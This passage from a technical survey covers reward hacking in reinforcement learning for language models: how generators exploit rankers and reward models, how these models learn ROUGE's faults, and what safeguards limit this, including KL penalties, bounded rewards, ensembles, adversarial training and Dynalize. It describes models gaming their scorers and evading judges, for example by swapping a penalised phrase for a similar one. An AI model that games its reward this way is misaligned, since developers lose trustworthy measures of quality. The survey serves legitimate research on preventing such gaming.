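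Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter generator for clinical counselling and for story writing. In both tasks the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. They had a language model list the habits that the reward model seemed to overrate. In one experiment they retrained the reward model on those habits, but the generator still exploited it.

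One possible reason is that correcting only the known faults leaves the unknown ones in place, and the generator learns to exploit them as training continues. Cooper updates its reward model throughout the run, so the updates can respond to changes in the generator's behaviour. Cooper also uses reference answers, while a reward model for counselling has to learn from judgments of quality that no program can check.

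### Faults that the ranker shares with its labels

JGR gets new labels each time it updates the ranker, but they all come from ROUGE. Copying shows why this is a problem. In this example, the reference is "queens park rangers host chelsea on sunday", and we assume that the article opens with the sentence in the first row.

| Candidate | Reference words shared | ROUGE-1 F-score |
|---|---|---|
| queens park rangers host chelsea on sunday in the premier league at loftus road | 7 of 7 | 0.67 |
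| qpr play chelsea at loftus road this sunday | 2 of 7 | 0.27 |

The copied sentence easily gets the highest ROUGE score. If this happens often, the ranker learns to reward copying and the generator copies more. Retraining the ranker reinforces the error because the new candidates are also scored with ROUGE, and checking the ranker against ROUGE doesn't reveal it.

Updating the ranker can even strengthen a fault such as a preference for copying. A frozen ranker that had learned this preference only vaguely might apply it inconsistently. One that retrains every 500 steps gets thousands of new examples from which to learn exactly how much copying ROUGE rewards. This is an inference from how the loss works, and Shen and colleagues' results don't establish whether JGR's generator copied more as training went on.

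The difference between ROUGE and Math-Verify therefore matters more than the difference between JGR's loss and Cooper's. Math-Verify typically errs by rejecting a right answer, which Cooper then doesn't use as a positive. ROUGE can give high scores to poor summaries, which then become positives.

### Forgetting and going round in circles

A ranker that trains only on the latest candidates can forget its earlier corrections. A neural network doesn't have a separate parameter for each feature of a summary, so updates that correct other errors can gradually bring an old error back. The simple formula leaves this out, because once no summary ends with a quotation, the gradient for the quotation bonus is zero and the bonus doesn't change.

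For example, a student might switch from made-up answers to unhelpful refusals and later back again. To keep the discriminator prepared for this, Ma and colleagues store 4,096 past comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from them. The student trains only on new replies.

Ma and colleagues tested the pool against GAD with two students, three judging models and four sets of prompts. The average score rose by between 1.0 and 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge, and all 24 comparisons favoured the pool. They acknowledge that the comparisons share prompts and students, so they amount to much less than 24 independent tests. Both methods used the same number of discriminator examples, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

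The discriminator also became steadier with the pool. In one run of 748 updates, GAD's discriminator scored more than half of the student's new replies above the teacher's six times. With the pool, this happened once. Each time, the student had briefly produced replies that the discriminator overrated, and the next updates corrected this.

At the rate Ma and colleagues add comparisons, however, the pool covers only about 16 updates. It can smooth out swings from one update to the next, but it would hold no comparisons from an exploit several hundred steps earlier. Guarding against that exploit's return would require a permanent store, like the full data set that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

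If the ranker forgets earlier corrections quickly enough, the two models could cycle. For example, the ranker learns to penalise quotations, so the generator switches to long lists of names. The ranker then learns to penalise the lists but forgets about quotations, so the generator returns to them. The summaries never improve, even though each correction works. Wolf and colleagues mention this as an open question about repeated retraining. Their results give some evidence against such a cycle, because true quality rose over the rounds in their best set-up. But there were only four rounds, and the generator started afresh in each one, which interrupts any cycle. The evidence so far supports short swings between the two models but doesn't show a lasting cycle.

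JGR has some protection because its reward also includes the metric, which stays fixed when the ranker is updated. A habit that lowers ROUGE always lowers that part of the generator's reward, even while the ranker overrates the habit. The protection may be weak in practice, since the ranker's scores probably vary much more than the metric's.

### Candidates that leave nothing to compare

A ranker that compares candidates for the same article can correct a habit only while some candidates lack it. If all three candidates in the earlier example end with a quotation, then $\sum_k p_k q_k$ and $q^+$ are both 1, so the gradient is zero and the ranker's bonus for ending with a quotation doesn't change, however bad the habit is. The bonus also adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it doesn't affect the generator's advantages. Reinforcement learning then neither strengthens nor removes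 the habit, and only the likelihood loss on human summaries still discourages it.

In the story-writing experiment of Baldo and colleagues, after the generator was trained on the reward model alone, almost every story it wrote contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Retraining a ranker on groups of those stories could hardly teach it to rank stories with the word lower, because almost all the stories it compared would contain it. Correcting the ranker would require stories from outside the current generator, such as ones written by humans or by an earlier version.

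Labels are also less reliable when the candidates are alike. Suppose real differences in quality among an article's candidates have a standard deviation of 4 ROUGE points, and chance matches of wording add independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between label and quality is then $4/\sqrt{4^2+2^2} = 0.89$. If the standard deviation of real quality shrinks to 1 point and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.45, and the ranker learns mostly from noise. The actual fall should be smaller, because near-copies would share some of the noise. JGR's candidates stayed fairly varied under joint training, which suggests that updating the ranker delays this problem if it starts early enough.

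Even perfect labels don't help if nearly all of them are the same. At the start of training in *RL Tango*, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to answer "incorrect" every time. To prevent this, the method weights each example by the inverse square root of the number of examples in its class. With 10 right solutions and 90 wrong ones, each right solution counts three times as much as a wrong one. *CoVerRL* (2026) reports a similar collapse when its verifier trained on unbalanced labels, and avoids it by using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

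The generator can also make the verifier's task too easy. *V1* (2026), which trains one model to both write and judge solutions, warns that training the verifier on pairs of wrong solutions can lead the generator to write empty ones, because they are easy to judge. The verifier can also hedge by scoring every solution 0.5, so the method rewards it only when its score is within 0.2 of the truth.

### When the labels come from the models themselves

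Without an answer key or reference text, a developer might have the ranker label the new texts itself. These labels give the ranker new training data but no information about its mistakes. If it overrates quotations, it will label summaries with quotations as the best, and training on those labels will make it overrate quotations further.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tests whether updating the verifier helps in image generation. A frozen verifier's agreement with an outside panel fell sharply as the generator changed. In a further run of five 2,000-step rounds, the verifier was updated between rounds on new images that it had labelled itself. Agreement recovered briefly after each update and then fell again. The highest agreement in a round dropped from 0.50 in the first to 0.19 in the last, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Updating a ranker on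 new outputs is not enough when the labels contain the ranker's own errors.

The risk of exploitation is greater if one model is both generator and ranker. The generator can raise a separate ranker's score only by changing its texts, but if the two share parameters, the update that trains the generator can also raise the reward by making the ranker more lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model trained this way drifted towards approving everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 steps.

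Two separate models can also drift together. The survey by Wang and colleagues recommends updating the evaluator but warns that, without outside evidence, the evaluator and generator can settle on the same shortcuts. If both come to treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, for example, the generator writes confidently and the evaluator gives the text high scores. Each update makes the two agree more, which looks like success if judged only by the evaluator's scores.

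A model can train successfully on its own labels for a while. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, describes training in which a model's most common answer to a question is treated as correct. At the start only 37% of those labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from one another and so didn't match a wrong label. If the generator starts giving the same wrong answer every time, that answer becomes the label and is rewarded.

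The same review compares frozen and updated versions of a reward based on the model's own confidence. The generator exploited the frozen version at around step 100 but did not exploit the updated one during the experiment's 150 steps. In longer runs by other researchers, confidence rewards collapsed too, so updating seems to have delayed exploitation here without removing its cause.

A small number of outside labels can prevent exploitation, but experiments differ on how many are needed. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator learned to make its evaluator approve wrong answers, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. *Checking the Checkers*, however, cites an experiment in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse only when the experimenters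 chose the problems carefully rather than at random. The two results come from different training methods, so neither gives a safe minimum for a system like JGR.

The kind of mistakes in the labels may matter as much as how many there are. *JURY-RL* (2026) accepts the most common answer only if a program can verify a formal proof of it. These labels had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for a language model acting as judge. Averaging precision and recall gives almost the same score for both methods, but training was stable with the proofs and noisier with the judge. As with Cooper's rule, missing some right answers did less harm than approving wrong ones, since a generator can learn to produce more of whatever the scorer wrongly approves.

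## Other safeguards and what they cost

Retraining a ranker helps only if the new labels are correct, and it requires fresh candidates throughout the run. The table lists five other ways to limit exploitation and the kind of ranker error that each mainly limits: noise, errors on texts unlike the training candidates, or faults that the ranker learned from its labels.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Errors it mainly limits | Main cost |
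|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | How far the generator moves | Unfamiliar texts | Slows real improvement too |
| Bounded reward | How much a very high score earns | Unfamiliar texts | Very little |
| Several rankers | The score itself | Noise, and errors that differ between rankers | More models to train and run |
| Training on deliberately found failures | The ranker's training data | Unfamiliar texts | About three times the computation |
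| Penalties written during training | The reward for particular habits | Unfamiliar texts and faulty labels, if a judge recognises the fault | A large model reads every text |

### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty lowers the reward of texts that training has made much more probable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the new reward as

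$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a summary is now 20 times as probable as it was under the starting model and $\beta$ is 0.1, it loses 0.3 points. In the usual implementation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, every token carries its own share of the penalty, while the reward model's score comes only at the end of the text.

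Ideal training with this penalty multiplies the odds of a habit by $e^{b/\beta}$, where $b$ is the number of points the habit adds to the score. This is Aouad and colleagues' formula with $\lambda = 1/\beta$.

Take again the ranker that wrongly gives 2 extra points for ending with a quotation, as 0.1% of BART's summaries do. Suppose that it also rightly gives 1 extra point for mentioning the handshake, as 10% of them do. If neither habit affects the other, training has these results:

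| $\beta$ | Summaries with the handshake | Summaries ending with a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 75% |

The penalty holds the quotation back because it was rare to begin with. It also holds back the handshake, because the penalty does not depend on which habit is the mistake. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs were equally probable at the start and the reward model scores the worse one higher, the worse one ends up more probable at every value of $\beta$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* accordingly calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the reward.

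Results differ on how much the penalty helps. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raised its weight $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 and got a lower learned reward but a higher win rate with an outside judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training with a tuned penalty raised a three-billion-parameter model's win rate from 26.3% to 52.8%, but a half-billion-parameter model's win rate rose only from 12.8% to 16.9%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and at every weight the generator exploited its judge about as badly as it did without a penalty.

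These weights aren't comparable, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on its size relative to the spread of the ranker's scores. In JGR that ratio would drift during training, because the softmax loss keeps spreading the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal generator as halving $\beta$.

Some recent large runs leave the penalty out. At least one of the examples in the Wasserstein paper used rewards checked by rules, which are harder to exploit, so these examples are weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary with a learned ranker. Leaving it out saves memory and time, because the penalty requires running a copy of the starting model on every sampled text. JGR's likelihood term doesn't need this copy.

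### Bounding the reward

Fu and colleagues limit how much a high score can earn. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the reward model's score $r$ with

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the starting model's response to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response. Improving from level with the old response to 2 points above it raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88. Going from 3 points above to 5 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.99, so the generator has little to gain from extreme scores. Those are also the least reliable scores: the estimated probabilities matched an outside judge's preferences only up to about 0.8.

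Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small general language model, with each of several methods for one pass through the data. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained model's outputs with the starting model's, correcting for length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around a running average | 0.0% |
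| Score from a reward model with averaged weights (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because the running average rises with the scores, which raises the ceiling. During a second pass of training, the WARM and rescaled versions declined, while PAR stayed fairly steady.

The table exaggerates what a careful developer would gain from PAR. An earlier version of the unshaped model, saved before the collapse, would have done far better than 0.1%, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version in a run. PAR mainly lengthens the period in which stopping training gives a good model.

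JGR would probably benefit less from PAR. Fu and colleagues suspect that much of PAR's effect comes from stabilizing the critic in actor-critic training, and neither JGR nor GRPO has a critic. With GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with unshaped rewards and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, it ended slightly higher with unshaped rewards (84%) than with PAR (81%).

PAR adds little computation because one reference response per prompt was enough. In JGR, the ranker would have to rescore those responses after each block of ranker training, since the level of its scores shifts. The sigmoid also preserves the order of candidates for the same article, so a copied sentence that the ranker scores above a better summary still gets the higher reward.

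### Combining several rankers

If different rankers make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any text on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five rankers score three summaries:

| Summary | Five scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
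|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good one | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| One that a single ranker overrates | 3.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| One that all five overrate | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

The average ranks the second summary above the good one. The two cautious formulas correct this, but none of the three helps with the last summary.

Coste and colleagues used simulated preferences and deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. When they picked the best of many responses, quality never declined under either cautious formula. Under reinforcement learning, they also needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent a decline. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, and the generator ended up noticeably worse.

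Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached less optimistic conclusions. They first had to deal with the fact that training on preference pairs fixes only the differences between a ranker's scores, not their overall level. If one ranker happens to score every summary of an article 5 points lower than the others do, it always supplies the minimum, and the other rankers have no effect. To prevent this, they added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. In JGR, subtracting each ranker's average score over the article's candidates would also work.

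In one study, researchers pre-trained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out examples, but their scores differed on texts from the trained generator, especially between reward models with different pre-training. On summaries of Reddit posts, using a single reward model to pick the best candidate beat the starting model 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Using five reward models together raised this to 87.3% when all five were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, and to 90% when each was pre-trained separately.

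Even the separately pre-trained models shared some errors. The share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. In the data, people had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying. Every model learned this preference and extended it in the same way to lengths outside its training data. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning near the training data, but it can disappear far from it.

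Later work has reduced the computing resources ensembles need more clearly than it has removed the errors their members share. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared model and got results similar to those of three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites evidence that small trainable add-ons throughout the model work better than separate final layers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that different seeds, or even different models, don't guarantee different errors once a generator optimises against them. Five JGR rankers would also share ROUGE's faults, because all five would be trained on data labelled using ROUGE.

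### Training on deliberately found failures

A developer can also look for the ranker's mistakes before the generator finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train an attacker for this:

1. The attacker is a language model that learns by reinforcement learning. It earns a high reward for a response that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low.
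2. A filter keeps only responses on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary ones.
3. About 1,000 of these go into the training data as rejected responses, each paired with an ordinary response as the preferred one.
4. The target model trains again from scratch, and the attack starts over. After two rounds it no longer succeeded.

The attacker found faults in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human annotators agreed that the attacker's response was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the reward model.

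Generators trained on the corrected reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps. As with PAR, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse.

The method misses any response that both reward models overrate. Its experiments also suggest a weakness in ensembles that subtract the variance. Disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's responses. Penalising small disagreements therefore adds noise to training, and only large ones are a good sign of a fault.

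### Dynalize: penalties written during training

All four of these safeguards depend on what the reward models learned from their labels. Dynalize, a method that Baldo and colleagues developed, adds an outside opinion. A language model reads the generator's texts during training and describes bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A second language model, the judge, then checks every new text for those habits. Each habit it finds costs the text half a point:

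$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - 0.5\,n(x,y).$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of currently penalized habits that the judge finds in the text. A reply that scores 1.6 but shows three of these habits earns 0.1, less than a reply that scores 0.9 and shows none.

Every five training steps, the first model receives 32 recent texts with their scores, each marked to show whether its advantage was positive. It looks for flaws in the texts that training is reinforcing and can add one penalty at a time, if the flaw appears in responses to at least two prompts. A further check discards penalties that repeat existing ones. A penalty is removed from the list when none of the sampled texts trigger it. The process runs in the background during training.

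Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on two tasks, with 200 training steps and 512 texts per step in each:

- In clinical counselling, the generator wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The prompts came from 10,000 private conversation samples, and the reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The outside benchmark, MindEval, rates conversations with 50 simulated patients from 1 to 6.
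- In creative writing, the generator wrote short stories for 12,414 prompts, and the reward model had learned from human preferences between stories. The outside benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, rates 96 stories on a scale that runs to 100.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
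| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize raised both the best and final scores, while PAR and adversarial training hardly raised the best score. Scores with Dynalize still fell from their peak by 0.12 and 1.6 points on the two benchmarks, a little over a third of the fall without penalties. The table compares single runs, and the model that wrote the penalties also graded both benchmarks. For counselling, two other graders gave Dynalize leads of 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from the original grader.

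Over a whole run, the first model wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for story writing, though the counselling penalties were never all on the list at once. These covered replies that ask several questions at once, offer a menu of options or lecture the patient on neuroscience. The story penalties covered stories that go on past their ending or in which one short speech wins over an opponent. Without penalties, more than 90% of counselling replies had at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply had more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% without penalties. With Dynalize, it rose at the same rate until a penalty covered it. This delay is the method's main limit, since it can suppress a habit only after the habit has spread.

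The habits also appeared in the generator's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In story writing without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on these habits by adding about 15,000 pairs to its 30,000 training examples. Each pair contrasted a high-scoring reply that showed none of the habits with one that showed at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% versus 78.5%), and the generator exploited it mostly through different habits. Dynalize with the retrained reward model still did better than that model alone. It also did better when the generator held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient.

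This safeguard requires a 35-billion-parameter judge to read every text, about 102,000 in a run. JGR's generator, which is a small fraction of the judge's size, also writes 512 summaries per update, but it trains for about 6,500 updates, so the judge would have to read about 3.3 million summaries.

### If the generator exploits the judge

A penalty gives the generator a reason to avoid being flagged by the judge, which it may manage without dropping the habit itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every component added to a reward gives the generator something new to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, generators learned to write responses that a language-model judge rated highly but a stronger judge rated poorly. Baldo and colleagues don't report testing directly for this problem in Dynalize. One of their sample replies after training opens with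 "Got it.", which serves much the same purpose as the penalised "Okay", though a single example can't show a trend.

Under this formula the judge can only subtract points, which limits the damage from habits it misses. If the generator fools it completely, training falls back to the reward model alone. But a habit the judge no longer detects looks like one that has disappeared, so its penalty may be dropped from the list. The model that writes the penalties could detect the habit again, since it reads the texts separately. False alarms could do more harm. If the judge wrongly flags a useful clarifying question, the generator learns to stop asking it, and no reward restores it. Having people read a sample of flagged and unflagged texts would catch either problem.

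### Choosing what to do

No experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole. It combines results from different tasks and models, so its thresholds are rules of thumb.

1. If a program can check what matters, such as a final answer or a unit test, use that check as the reward. Cooper's updated reward model added only about half a point to its rule. A ranker is worth adding if the rule gives most groups of candidates the same result.
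2. If the only formula available is an overlap metric such as ROUGE, read the 50 or so texts that it scores highest. If readers would have picked them too, the metric can label data for a ranker. If not, find better labels first, because a ranker trained on the metric will learn the same faults.
3. Freeze the ranker if it will only choose among finished texts, or if the run is short and you save the generator often. Bound the reward and add a weak KL penalty, since both are cheap. Test the ranker on the generator's new texts throughout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a good fit to existing labels doesn't show that a reward model is reliable on the texts that training will seek out.
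4. Update the ranker if its agreement with trusted labels falls on new candidates. The labels must come from outside the ranker, and the training data should include some older candidates. If the ranker is the only possible source of labels, stop the run at this point instead.
5. If the ranker still agrees with its labels but held-out measures are falling, suspect the labels. Updating would teach the ranker the same fault more precisely. Collect human comparisons, or penalise the particular habits that readers object to.
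6. Stop the run if held-out quality falls by more than its usual variation at two or three checks in a row while the ranker's score rises, or if the candidates become near-copies of each other. Then go back to the saved version with the best held-out score. Without a held-out measure, a bounded reward offers a rough substitute: in Fu and colleagues' experiments, the win rate was still high when the reward levelled off.
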